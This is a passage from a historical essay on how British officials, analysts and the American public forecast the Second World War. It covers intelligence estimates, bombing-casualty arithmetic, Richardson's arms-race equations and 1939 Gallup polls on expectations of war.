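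By 1931 officials had reasons to doubt the Ten Year Rule, the planning assumption that Britain would not fight a major war for ten years. That spring Sir George Milne, the head of the army, told the Committee of Imperial Defence that nothing was clearer than the gradual emergence of a "revisionist bloc", made up of the defeated countries and Italy. The bloc he described had formed within about five years. In April 1931 the head of the navy reported that in a war the fleet could no longer protect British trade. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wanted to abandon the rule, but his foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, fought to keep it. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, the next chapter of the official history, records that the committee renewed the rule in June.

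Japan's attack on Shanghai early in 1932 led Britain to abandon the Ten Year Rule. The Chiefs of Staff wrote of "the writing on the wall", and the Cabinet cancelled the rule on 23 March, adding that the services should not take this as permission to spend more regardless of the economic crisis. The decision was sound, though hardly anyone involved was thinking mainly of Germany. In 1931 the General Staff still regarded France as the overarmed power that kept Europe tense, and for most of the 1920s planners had measured home defence against a French attack that they did not expect.

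The same files contain a forecast that anthologies are unlikely to reprint because it was wrong. In 1925 the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the committee that danger signs would appear in Europe before any major clash in the Far East. He also expected that Britain and the United States could keep Japan in check by standing together. Japan moved first, and the two countries did little more than try to mediate.

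### Two reports from Berlin

Sir Horace Rumbold had been British ambassador in Berlin since 1928. On 26 April 1933, twelve weeks after Hitler became chancellor, he sent the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, a despatch of about five thousand words on Hitler's intentions. He summarised *Mein Kampf*, which argued that life is a struggle, that a nation that stops fighting dies, and that Germany must find land in eastern Europe. He also described how the government was already putting schools, youth movements and labour camps on a military footing. Because these actions matched the book, Rumbold thought it would be a mistake to hope that office would moderate Hitler. Germany was still weak, so he expected Hitler to talk of peace while he rearmed, and to lull his neighbours until he could deal with them one by one, but gave no date. Simon circulated the despatch to the Cabinet. Rumbold retired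 that summer, aged 64.

George Messersmith, the American consul general in Berlin, reached a similar conclusion. His office dealt with Americans whom Nazi storm troopers had beaten in the street. In June 1933 he wrote privately to William Phillips, the under secretary of state, that he wished people at home could understand how deliberately the German government was building up a martial spirit. If it stayed in power for another year and carried on in the same way, he wrote, it would go far towards making Germany a danger to world peace for years to come. He called some of its leaders "psychopathic cases". Unlike most warnings of the time, his depended on a condition that anyone could check a year later, and that condition was met.

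Both men reached their conclusion without secret intelligence, yet few of their readers drew the same one. In *The Shadows of Total War* (Chickering and Förster, 2003), the historian Gerhard Weinberg offers two explanations. After the slaughter of 1914–18, it seemed too absurd to consider that anyone would start another such war on purpose. Many people also assumed, as they still do, that politicians don't mean the more outrageous things they say. Weinberg has met this second assumption himself. He often cites a 1927 document that describes Hitler's aims as worldwide, and almost every time a copy editor asks whether he means 1937.

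The sceptics of 1933 had some reason to doubt that *Mein Kampf* still described Hitler's aims, since politicians often drop what they wrote in opposition and the book was by then about eight years old. Rumbold had compared the book with the government's conduct, so his case was stronger than that of someone who merely quoted it and guessed that Hitler had not changed his mind.

### The Defence Requirements Committee and Vansittart

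Germany left the League of Nations in October 1933. The next month the Cabinet set up the Defence Requirements Committee, under the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Maurice Hankey, to advise on how to meet Britain's "worst deficiencies". Its members included the three Chiefs of Staff, Sir Warren Fisher of the Treasury and Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office. They started from a ruling that the chief danger for the moment lay in the Far East, but soon concluded that Germany was the "ultimate potential enemy", a phrase Fisher used in a paper of January 1934.

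According to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, the committee had plenty of evidence that Germany would pursue its aims without deferring to its neighbours, but none that Hitler wanted to fight Britain. Britain had promised at Locarno to uphold Germany's western borders, and this promise was more likely to draw it into a war as Germany rearmed, which Germany clearly intended to do. The General Staff thought Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939. The committee's report of February 1934 therefore proposed a five-year programme costing about £71 million, roughly half of it for the army, to fix the worst gaps in Britain's defences by early 1939. Ministers cut the total by about a third and the army's share by about half, and chose to rely on a larger air force to deter Germany.

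This is one of the best forecasts of the period. It named the enemy, gave the right year five years ahead and explained how Britain would become involved. The date was partly luck, though, because the General Staff was estimating when Germany would be ready for war. Hitler's latest date in the Hossbach notes was 1943–45, but he went to war before Germany was ready.

British planners kept 1939 as the assumed year of war. The Chiefs of Staff Sub-Committee had its planners work out how Britain should fight a war that arose from German aggression in that year, with Britain, France and Belgium on one side and Germany on the other. It called this an "arbitrary assumption". Belgium in fact stayed neutral until Germany invaded it in May 1940. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament, judges that the pre-war plans forecast the first months of the war in north-western Europe fairly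 well. They bore no relation to what followed, when Germany conquered western Europe and much of western Russia, and Japan overran south-east Asia.

Vansittart went further than the committee. In the spring of 1933 he wrote that the Nazi regime would "loose off another European war just so soon as it feels strong enough". He kept writing such memoranda, long and full of literary allusions, for the next four years. In December 1936 he told ministers that Britain would not be strong enough until 1939 and that the Foreign Office had to hold the situation until then, with no certainty that it could.

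At the start of 1938 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, moved Vansittart out of the top post at the Foreign Office and made him chief diplomatic adviser, a new position with a grand title and little influence. Chamberlain found him an obstacle to a settlement with Germany, but Vansittart had also been badly damaged by the outcry over the plan of December 1935, which he had helped to draft and which would have handed Italy much of Ethiopia. He had backed the plan because he thought Britain could keep Mussolini away from Hitler, a forecast that turned out poorly. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, wanted him gone too. Gibbs finds that the Chiefs of Staff in the end gave appeasement substantial support, so Vansittart was at odds with the military chiefs as well as the politicians.

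### Counting German aircraft

How dangerous Germany was depended partly on numbers, and the size of its air force alarmed people most. On 28 November 1934 Churchill, who was no longer a minister, gave the House of Commons one statement about the present and three about the future. The official history makes it possible to check all four, but only the first against German records.

| Churchill in November 1934 | What the record shows |
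|---|---|
| The German air force is already approaching equality with the Royal Air Force | Wrong. At the end of 1934 German first-line squadrons had 146 aircraft. Britain had 880, of which 560 were at home |
| In a year it will be at least as strong | Close, if the Air Ministry was right to expect about 900 German aircraft by the end of 1935 |
| By the end of 1936 it will be nearly half as strong again | Right or wrong depending on the count. That autumn the British put it at about 1,100, against 696 of their own at home |
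| In 1937 it will be almost twice as strong | Close for aircraft at home. The British expected about 1,500 German aircraft that spring, roughly twice their own home force of the previous autumn |

In the third row, the German lead over the home force was 58 per cent. Including the 292 aircraft that British plans allowed for squadrons overseas reduces the lead to about 11 per cent. Churchill was therefore badly wrong about 1934 but much closer on the trend. The German air ministry held 565 aircraft of first-line types at the end of 1934, but many lacked engines or other essential parts. An honest informant could have arrived at an alarming figure by counting all of them.

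Hitler added to the confusion in March 1935, when he told Simon and Eden that his air force already equalled Britain's. Secret information that the Air Ministry trusted contradicted him, and his own officials at first denied that he could have said it. But Churchill's speeches had already shaken ministers' faith in the Air Ministry's sources. The British approved a larger air expansion programme that spring. Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935), the record of the Commons debate on the programme on 22 May, also includes a welcome for Hitler's latest speech as a contribution to a general settlement.

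The Air Staff's long-range estimates of German air strength rose steeply. In the summer of 1934 it expected Germany to stop at three or four air divisions, or 1,500 to 2,400 aircraft. By the autumn of 1936 it was warning of at least 4,000. Wark (2010), in *The Ultimate Enemy*, a study of British intelligence first published in 1985, finds the same swing across all the services and divides it into four periods. Until 1935 the British knew little because of German secrecy. A hopeful "honeymoon" followed, when the two governments exchanged some information. From the autumn of 1936 to the autumn of 1938 the estimates were far too gloomy, and in the last year before the war the intelligence staffs became more confident again, with little reason.

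Wark argues that these moods followed the government's preconceptions more closely than events in Germany. The staffs also counted men and machines but paid too little attention to their quality. He calls the result a classic intelligence failure, since the British had identified the enemy correctly but misunderstood the kind of threat it posed. The gloomy reports of 1937 and 1938 overestimated Germany and gave ministers another reason to appease it.

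Published estimates were often wrong too. *The German Air Force* (1939), an anonymous article in a British engineering journal, complained that no other subject attracted wilder misstatements and that claims of German superiority had helped to form opinion at the time of Munich. Time (1939) printed estimates by the American writer Major George Fielding Eliot that Germany could build 1,000 military aircraft a month in wartime and Britain 600, but reported that military professionals put the British figure nearer 240. In 1939 British factories built about 7,900 aircraft of all types, or some 660 a month, and German factories about 8,300, or 690. These totals include trainers, so the comparison is rough, but Eliot's estimate for Britain was far closer than the professionals', although he overestimated German output by nearly half.

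Fearing the German air force, British officials had forecast mass casualties in the first weeks of war, but in September 1939 the German government had no plan for an immediate assault on London. A passenger plane set off the sirens there a few minutes after Chamberlain announced the war.

### Three false alarms and a miss

Between May 1938 and March 1939 the British government reacted to three reports of imminent German attacks that did not take place.

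The first concerned Czechoslovakia. On 19 and 20 May 1938 Prague and London received reports that German divisions were moving towards the Czechoslovak border. The Czechoslovak government called up reservists, France stood by its alliance, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, warned Berlin that Britain might not be able to keep out of a war. British military attachés toured the German side of the border and found nothing unusual. Newspapers abroad announced that Hitler had backed down, which infuriated him because he had not been about to attack. On 30 May he signed a directive declaring his "unalterable decision" to smash Czechoslovakia in the near future. He had already wanted to destroy the country, but the scare probably hurried him.

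In January 1939 Halifax gave his colleagues secret reports that Hitler was planning to invade the Netherlands and perhaps bomb London without warning. Some came from Germans who opposed Hitler, and some came through Vansittart, who had kept his private informants after losing his post. No such plan existed at the time, but ministers agreed that Britain would have to fight if Germany attacked the Netherlands, and they approved detailed military talks with France.

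In a speech on 10 March, Sir Samuel Hoare, the home secretary, looked forward to a golden age of peace and prosperity in Europe. German troops entered Prague five days later.

On 17 March, with the British government badly shaken, Virgil Tilea, the Romanian minister in London, told Halifax that Germany had given his country something close to an ultimatum over its trade. The Romanian government denied it, but by then the British were asking other governments what they would do if Germany attacked Romania. At the end of the month Ian Colvin, a British journalist just back from Berlin, told Chamberlain that a German attack on Poland was near. On 31 March Britain promised to support Poland. Hitler did not order his forces to prepare for the attack until 3 April, when he told them to be ready at any time from 1 September.

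German troops did later enter all three countries, reaching the Sudetenland within five months of the first scare, the Netherlands sixteen months after the second, and Romania by the end of 1940.

### What officials kept and what they released

Government files can correct a public record that is wrong. In November 1934 the Conservative leader Stanley Baldwin, answering Churchill, said that in a year Britain would still have nearly 50 per cent more aircraft in Europe than Germany. Listeners took him to be promising a lead in 1936 too, and in May 1935 he told the Commons that his forecast had been wrong. Anyone who relied on the speeches would have to score it as a failure. The papers behind it show that it was reasonable for October 1935, the date his advisers had in mind. They also show a worse fault, which a politician is unlikely to admit in his memoirs. Baldwin failed to mention a danger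 he had known about for four months. On 16 July 1934 he had signed a document whose appendix had the German air force overtaking the British one at the next stage of its expansion.

The files, however, tend to omit disagreements within departments. Gibbs warns that Cabinet papers usually cover a question only after each department has settled its own view. He could follow the ministers' debate in the winter of 1937–38 about restricting the army to a small role in Europe, but not any argument inside the War Office. If a major there warned that the policy would end in disaster, his paper would not be in the Cabinet record. A warning's effect is even harder to trace than its wording. In *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939*, Purves (1967) set out to establish how the estimates had influenced policy, but found the task too large and assessed only the estimates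 themselves.

Participants also chose what to publish and when. Lloyd George printed many of his own conference papers in 1938, when his doubts about the treaty looked wise. In 1943, with the United States at war, the State Department included Messersmith's letter of June 1933 in a published volume of documents on its pre-war diplomacy. The letter was genuine, but the department had picked it from thousands, knowing how events had turned out. Ordinary historians had to wait until the British government opened most of its files after thirty years. Even then, Wark could not see the records of the Secret Intelligence Service, the Joint Intelligence Committee or the naval intelligence staff, which would show how many other secret reports predicted attacks that never came.

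## Numerical models: bombing casualties and the arms race

Two interwar forecasts were explicit calculations using data from the First World War. British officials estimated how many civilians would die in air raids by multiplying a few numbers together, and the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described the arms race between hostile alliances with a pair of equations. Anyone can redo their calculations to see how well figures from one war carried over to the next.

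### Fifty casualties a ton

German air raids killed 1,413 people in Britain during the First World War, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), a post on a British government history blog. In the worst raid, on 13 June 1917, 20 Gotha bombers attacked London, killing 162 people and injuring 432.

*The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy (1950), describes how the Air Staff calculated a casualty rate from part of this record in 1924. The staff took sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18, which had killed 270 people and injured 818, and estimated that the raiders had dropped 21 tons of bombs. The 1,088 casualties came to 52 per ton, which the staff rounded to 50.

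Titmuss found several problems with this figure. The official history of the air war later put the tonnage at about 24.5, which gives roughly 45 casualties per ton. The total also included 130 people hit by shells from British anti-aircraft guns and 28 killed or injured in a rush for an East End shelter. Without them the rate is 38. Two of the sixteen raids, by only seventeen aircraft, caused over 40 per cent of the casualties, and one disaster at a printing works caused more than a tenth. The rate also could not have stayed constant, because people leave a city or find shelter once bombs start to fall.

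By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure had come from, but they went on using it.

### Six hundred thousand dead in sixty days

That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, while considering compensation for civilians, assumed that an air attack on Britain would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At 50 casualties a ton, 1.8 million casualties would require 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. Tonnage estimates rose as the Air Staff raised its estimates of German strength. Before the war, officials thought that Germany might be able to drop 3,500 tons on London in the first twenty-four hours and then average 700 tons a day for at least a fortnight.

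Each department then made its own estimates by multiplication. The Ministry of Health estimated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month and considered mass burials in lime instead. In April 1939 local authorities received a million burial forms. A committee on property damage used the rate from the worst twelve months of the First World War, £35,000 a ton, rather than the £14,250 a ton for the whole war, and concluded that the first three weeks might cost £550 million.

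Late in 1938 the Home Office raised the casualty rate to 72 a ton, after reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March, during the Spanish Civil War. About six months later it received figures for almost the whole war, which showed that 730 tons had been dropped on Barcelona, causing 17.2 casualties a ton, including 3.5 deaths. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the planners involved ever saw these figures.

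### Which number was wrong

*Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, compares the forecasts with what happened. Bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000. The table breaks down the error in the 1937 estimate.

| | 1937 estimate | Whole war | Estimate divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | About 71,000 | 0.5 |
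| Casualties per ton | 50 | 4.2 | 12 |
| Share of casualties who died | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 | 1.6 |
| Deaths | 600,000 | About 60,000 | 10 |

The casualty rate was by far the worst of the three inputs, as Titmuss also concluded. Officials forecast too little total tonnage, but they expected all of it to fall within two months. The bombs actually fell over five and a half years, and even from June 1940 to the end of 1941 they averaged only about 100 tons a day.

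The rate of 4.2 casualties a ton is a national average that includes bombs that fell on fields and villages. In night raids on large cities, a ton of high explosive caused between fifteen and twenty casualties. The Air Staff's rate was about three times too high for a city, and officials added to the error by applying it as if every bomb would land somewhere as crowded as central London. In the London region early in 1941, the rate ranged from about twenty casualties a ton in the densest districts to 2.9 in the least dense.

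Barcelona's figure of 17.2 is in the middle of the range for British cities. Applying Barcelona's 3.5 deaths a ton to 36,000 tons would have given a 1937 estimate of 126,000 deaths, about twice the real number instead of ten times. The First World War figures were a poor guide mainly because they came from 21 tons of bombs, while the later Barcelona figures came from 730. Their coming from an earlier war does not explain the difference, since the Spanish figures did too. The rate the Home Office took from a few days in Spain in March 1938 was as misleading as the one the Air Staff had taken from London.

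The forecast itself caused some of the remaining gap, because fear of huge casualties led the government to move children out of the cities and hand out shelters. These measures saved lives, although nobody can say how many. Britain also had a year to prepare because Germany did not attack London in September 1939.

*The expected holocaust* (2008), a post by the historian Brett Holman on the blog Airminded, uses the most pessimistic official figures of the late 1930s, which imply 168,000 people killed or seriously wounded on the first day and more than two million in sixty days. Holman calculates that such an attack would have been about 100 times more intense than the worst month of the actual bombing and about ten times more destructive than all of it.

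A forecast can also be right because two errors cancel out. In June 1940 two scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, calculated what a raid by 500 bombers would do to Coventry. A 1947 government publication reported that the German raid on the city had exactly confirmed their figures for damage and casualties. Titmuss pointed out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half the bombs the scientists had assumed. If the casualties did match, each bomb did about twice the harm the scientists had predicted.

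### Panic and homelessness

The forecasts of panic rested on even less evidence. A committee on air raid precautions reported in 1924 that the effect on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage. Its evidence included the crowds that had sheltered in London's Underground stations, as many as 300,000 people on one night in February 1918. Titmuss asked whether taking shelter was a sign of panic, given that hardly anyone had yet thought of air raid precautions. In 1938 eighteen psychiatrists and other specialists told the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant three to four million cases in six months. The London police asked for 17,000 soldiers to help control the expected exodus.

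Barcelona again provided better evidence. Professor Mira, a psychiatrist there, told the ministry in May 1939 that the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness. Londoners in 1940 also panicked far less than predicted.

Officials had tried to estimate the damage to houses, but they underestimated how much each ton of bombs would do. They had scarcely considered where the people who lived in those houses would sleep. A ton of high explosive on a large city made about eighty people temporarily homeless and another thirty-five permanently homeless. For every civilian who died, thirty-five lost the use of their homes. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been made homeless, temporarily or permanently.

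### Baldwin's bomber and the firestorms

On 10 November 1932, Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed and that "the bomber will always get through" (*A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin, 1932). The second phrase became the best-known expression of the fear of bombing. Baldwin was then Lord President of the Council, a senior Cabinet post, and not prime minister (Airminded). He argued that the defenders of a large town would have to divide the air above it into sectors of between ten and several hundred cubic miles, and that in cloud they would have little chance of finding an aircraft in one. He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than they killed yours. Baldwin doubted that another great war would come "just yet", but he expected it to wipe out European civilisation when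 it did.

Baldwin's conclusion was less clear than his warning. He dismissed the proposals at the Geneva disarmament conference, such as a ban on bombing civilians, because he thought no desperate country would keep to them. He wanted air forces abolished if possible, but recognised that airliners could carry bombs. The Spectator (1932) called the speech a psychological triumph that left its practical argument unresolved. Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019) describes a later debate in which Baldwin and Labour both accepted the phrase, but Baldwin concluded that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour concluded that building them was futile.

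Baldwin's geometric argument applied to pilots searching the sky by eye. British scientists demonstrated radar in 1935, and by 1940 it could direct fighters towards incoming bombers. The Germans lost so many aircraft in daylight that they turned mainly to night raids, when most bombers still got through.

Later bombing partly confirmed the fear. In the summer of 1943 British and American bombing of Hamburg killed about 37,000 people, most in one night's firestorm. The raids on Dresden in February 1945 killed up to 25,000. On the night of 9–10 March 1945 American bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo and killed at least 80,000 people. That is about 47 deaths a ton, nearly three times the 17 that British officials had assumed. The British figures covered only high explosive, with a note that incendiaries and gas might add an unspecified number, so they excluded the weapon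 that caused most of the deaths in Tokyo.

So the planners of 1937 were not foolish to think bombers could kill hundreds of thousands of people. But Baldwin expected towns to suffer in the first five minutes of a war, and these raids came after years of fighting, when Britain and the United States had far more heavy bombers than Germany ever built.

The raids didn't produce the quick surrender that air-power enthusiasts had promised either. Germany fought on for 21 months after Hamburg, and Japan for five months after the Tokyo raid. *Forecasts of Future War* (Albright 1972), a study by an American air force officer, quotes the Italian general Giulio Douhet's claim that events would prove him right "with mathematical certainty". It lists three assumptions that Douhet and his allies had never tested: that the next war would be total, that each side would attack the other's will to fight by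 any means, and that aircraft could do the job. The first two largely came true. The third did not hold until about 1943, and even then morale did not collapse as predicted.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a Quaker and a conscientious objector who drove an ambulance on the Western Front. Between journeys he tried to calculate a weather forecast by hand, for a day in 1910 whose weather he already knew. He calculated that air pressure would rise by 145 millibars in six hours, but it had hardly changed. His method was sound, and modern forecasters use similar methods on computers. *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, an encyclopedia entry whose main part is by the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, traces his work on war to the same way of thinking. He treated the arms race as a process with its own momentum, like the weather.

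He printed a first version privately in 1919 and published the equations in the journal *Nature* in 1935, when Time reported them as a mathematical account of how two nations approach war. The full theory appeared in 1939 as *Generalized Foreign Politics*. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives the equations in this form:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

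d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

The variables *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of armament, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which they change over time, *t*. The defence coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. The terms with *α* and *β* represent fatigue and expense, which hold a country back more as its spending rises. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, and are positive if a country is dissatisfied and negative if it is content.

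To see whether spending settles, suppose there is a pair of levels at which neither side changes, and something pushes the two sides away from it by *X* and *Y*. The grievances cancel out, leaving d*X*/d*t* = *kY* − *αX* and d*Y*/d*t* = *lX* − *βY*. Now look for solutions in which both gaps change in proportion to e^(*λt*), so that they grow if *λ* is positive and shrink if it is negative. This requires (*λ* + *α*)*X* = *kY* and (*λ* + *β*)*Y* = *lX*. Multiplying the two together gives

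*λ*² + (*α* + *β*)*λ* + (*αβ* − *kl*) = 0.

Both roots of this equation are real, and they add up to −(*α* + *β*), which is negative. Their product is *αβ* − *kl*. If *αβ* is greater than *kl*, both roots are negative, so the gaps shrink towards zero and spending settles. If *αβ* is less than *kl*, one root is positive and the gaps grow without limit. An arms race is therefore stable when expense restrains the two countries more than fear drives them.

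Suppose two countries have *α* = *β* = 0.5 a year and *g* = *h* = £10 million a year, and react weakly to each other, with *k* = *l* = 0.3. Because *αβ* (0.25) is greater than *kl* (0.09), spending settles at £50 million each, where 0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 0. If a scare pushes both budgets up to £90 million, they fall back to about £55 million within ten years. If the countries react more strongly, with *k* = *l* = 0.6, then *kl* is 0.36, which is greater than *αβ*, and budgets that start at £50 million each climb to about £147 million after five years and £308 million after ten.

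Grievances do not affect stability, but they affect whether an unstable pair races or disarms. If both countries in the second case are content, with *g* = *h* = −£10 million, the balance point is £100 million each. They still race out of fear alone if they start just above it, but disarm if they start just below it. Richardson thought much of what people condemned as aggression was defensiveness of this kind.

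In Richardson's model, armament levels fall below zero as nations disarm, which makes no sense for a number of guns. *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938) dealt with this by redefining *x*, the armament level, as threats minus co-operation (mainly trade).

### From 1909 to the 1930s

Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The alliances were about the same size, so he assumed that *k* = *l* and *α* = *β*, which let him add the two equations together. The yearly increase in total spending should then be a straight-line function of the total. Five years of budgets gave him four yearly increases, which lay almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.73 a year. On that line, the increase was zero when total spending was about £194 million.

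| Year | Defence budgets of the four countries (£ million) | Excess over £194 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 5.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 10.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 20.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 44.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 95.0 |

Richardson took £194 million as the amount of arms spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. Spending above that amount roughly doubled every year. The excess was only £5 million in 1909, so he thought that slightly smaller budgets or slightly more trade might have tipped Europe towards co-operation. Futility Closet quotes his remark that the regularity gave foreign politics before 1914 a "rather machine-like quality".

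Rapoport found the fit less than impressive because Richardson had so many constants to adjust and only four observations. Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that budgets follow the same exponential curve if arms makers and generals at home push them up, or if both sides are reacting to a third country. More than half of the increase from 1912 to 1913 came from Germany alone, and the totals do not show whether Germany was responding to France and Russia or to pressure at home.

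For the 1930s Richardson had worse data. Countries had left the gold standard, so there was no common measure of spending, and Soviet figures were scarce. According to Rapoport, he made rough estimates of the coefficients from the speed of British disarmament after 1918 and of German rearmament under Hitler. These estimates were well inside the unstable region, so the theory pointed to a second world war. But the blog post *Predicting war by mathematics* (Alex, 2021) repeats a press account of an August 1938 talk in which Richardson supposedly found "no chance of war". I trust Rapoport more than this second-hand quotation.

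Even on Rapoport's account, this was a structural forecast with no date. The equations do not specify when an arms race becomes a war, and as Smith notes, runaway spending could in principle end in bankruptcy instead. Richardson himself called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The simplification that had worked for 1909–13 also did not fit the 1930s. The two alliances before 1914 were alike and were arming against each other, while in 1933 Germany began to rearm against neighbours who were not rearming. In Richardson's terms, the race was at first driven mostly by *g*, a constant that the user has to supply. Rumbold's despatch from Berlin was a better guide to its size in 1933 than the model was.

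Later tests suggest that the coefficients do not stay constant for long, even within a single rivalry. Smith reports fairly good evidence that India and Pakistan reacted to each other's military spending in a stable way from 1962 to 1997. That pattern then seems to have broken down, around the time both countries openly became nuclear powers. He concludes that there is generally little evidence for stable Richardson-type equations.

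### Counting wars

After retiring in 1940, Richardson stopped relying on one arms race and listed every war he could find since about 1820. Brian Hayes's article *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (*American Scientist*, 2002) describes the 315 conflicts on the list that killed more than about 300 people. To find out whether outbreaks of war clustered, became more frequent or came in cycles, Richardson compared them with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that are equally likely to happen at any time. If an average of *p* wars begin each year, the chance of exactly *n* beginning in a given year is e^(−*p*)*p*ⁿ/*n*!.

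The dates on which the wars began and ended fitted this formula closely, as did a separate list by the American scholar Quincy Wright. Richardson found no clear trend, only a slight sign that one war makes another more likely. He also found evidence of an arms race before just 13 of the 315 wars, an awkward result given his own equations for arms races. That figure shows that most wars begin without an arms race, but not how often arms races end in war, because a list of wars leaves out the races that ended peacefully.

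*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), by the American researcher Aaron Clauset, repeats the test with modern methods on wars between states, which broke out on average 1.91 years apart. At that rate, the formula predicts no new war between states in 59 per cent of years, one in 31 per cent and two or more in 10 per cent. Clauset finds Richardson largely right. His related work suggests that the lack of very large wars since 1945 could still be luck, and would have to continue for roughly another century before statisticians could rule that out. The Norwegian statisticians Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort, with the political scientist Håvard Mokleiv Nygård, disagree and find signs that wars became less deadly after about 1950.

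The pattern also looks different for individual pairs of countries. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds many short gaps and a few very long ones between successive conflicts involving the same two states. A steady yearly risk would not produce that mix of gaps. Two countries that have just fought are more likely to fight again soon, and the risk falls the longer they stay at peace.

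A particular war can be foreseeable even if wars begin at a fairly steady rate, just as a neighbour who smells smoke can predict a house fire even though the national rate of fires is fairly steady. Richardson's list gives forecasters a base rate. In 1919 it would have contained one war on the scale of the First World War in about a hundred years. A steady risk of 1 in 100 a year gives an 18 per cent chance of another within twenty years. Adding the Second World War raises the rate to about 1 in 65 and the twenty-year chance to about 26 per cent. Because each estimate rests on only one or two wars, either could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

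## Opinion polls and the first forecasting experiments

A base rate of 1 in 65 or 1 in 100 a year was not enough to judge in January 1939 whether war would come by Christmas. By then, pollsters were putting that question to ordinary Americans. George Gallup had founded the American Institute of Public Opinion in 1935. He made his name the next year, when the magazine *Literary Digest* predicted from a huge postal poll that Alf Landon would beat President Roosevelt, who won easily. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, dates the end of straw polls and the rise of self-proclaimed "scientific" polls from that failure. According to Berinsky, Powell and colleagues, in *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, four organisations ran more than 400 national surveys between 1936 and 1945.

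### War "this year"

In the first half of 1939, Gallup asked at least three times, in the same words, whether there would be a war "between any of the big European countries this year".

| Interviews | Yes | No | Time left before the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–17 January | 44% | 56% | Seven and a half months |
| 23–28 March | 51% | 49% | Five months |
| 4–9 May | 32% | 68% | Not quite four months |

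The March interviews began eight days after German troops entered Prague. By May there had been no new invasion for several weeks, and two in three Americans expected no war that year. Hitler had already ordered his forces to prepare to attack Poland, but the public could not have known that, and their answers probably reflected the news.

People were better at predicting who would start the war. In January, 62 per cent thought Germany alone would be responsible, 20 per cent named Germany and Italy together, and 12 per cent named Italy alone.

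*America's Path*, an article that a New Zealand newspaper took from the Melbourne *Age*, reports that two years earlier, in 1937, only 16 per cent of Americans thought a major war was imminent. It also reports that "today more than half the voters expect war before January". This is almost certainly the 51 per cent from Gallup's March poll, since the article's other figures match his polls of March and early April. It is therefore not good evidence that opinion had swung back by August, when the article appeared. New Zealanders read it on 13 September, ten days after Britain declared war, when it must have made the American public look more far-sighted than it had been in May.

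### Why 44 per cent is not a probability

The 44 per cent in the January result is the share of people who expected war, not the probability of war. Gallup did not ask how sure they were. If everyone polled had put the chance of war that year at 40 per cent, that would have been an alarming forecast. But if people say yes only when they think war is more likely than not, the poll would have shown nobody expecting war.

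The same rule limits the average probability of war that the January answers could imply. The average is lowest, at 22 per cent, if the 44 per cent who said yes were barely over 50 per cent sure of war and everyone else was certain of peace. It is highest, at 72 per cent, if those who said yes were certain of war and everyone else was just under 50 per cent sure. In general, if a share *f* says yes, the average lies between *f*/2 and (1 + *f*)/2. The range is about 26 to 76 per cent for March and 16 to 66 per cent for May. These ranges overlap so much that the polls cannot prove that the average American thought war less likely in May than in March, although he probably did.

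The deadline creates another difficulty. "This year" meant the next fifty weeks in January but only the next thirty-four in May, so a person whose sense of danger had not changed should have become less likely to say yes. Suppose the January share was a probability and the risk was the same every day. The chance of peace for 350 days would then be 0.56, and the chance of war in the *d* days left in the year would be 1 − 0.56^(*d*/350), or 37 per cent in late March and 33 per cent in early May. The actual shares answering yes were 51 and 32 per cent.

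On this reading, Prague raised expectations well above the January level, and by May they had returned to it. That would mean Americans had not become more complacent over the winter and spring, though the drop from 44 to 32 suggests they had. Few of those interviewed can have reasoned this way, and the close match in May may be a coincidence. But anyone comparing two polls that ask about the same deadline has to allow for the shorter time left at the later poll.

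If the shares are scored as probabilities anyway, the three polls of 1939 have Brier scores of 0.31, 0.24 and 0.46. Their average, 0.34, is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent each time. The public did better in 1937 if "imminent" meant within the year, since 16 per cent then scores 0.03 and the average for 1937 and January 1939 is 0.17. Like the diplomat in the opening section, the public gave a low figure for a quiet year and a higher figure for a dangerous year.

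### Would America fight?

Gallup also asked whether the United States would be drawn into a European war. The share saying yes was 57 per cent in January, 58 per cent in March and 76 per cent in interviews from 28 July to 2 August. The Evening Star's *United States and War* (1939), a news agency report of 21 August, compared the latest figure with 38 per cent in 1937 and noted that the traditionally isolationist Midwest had the highest share, 78 per cent.

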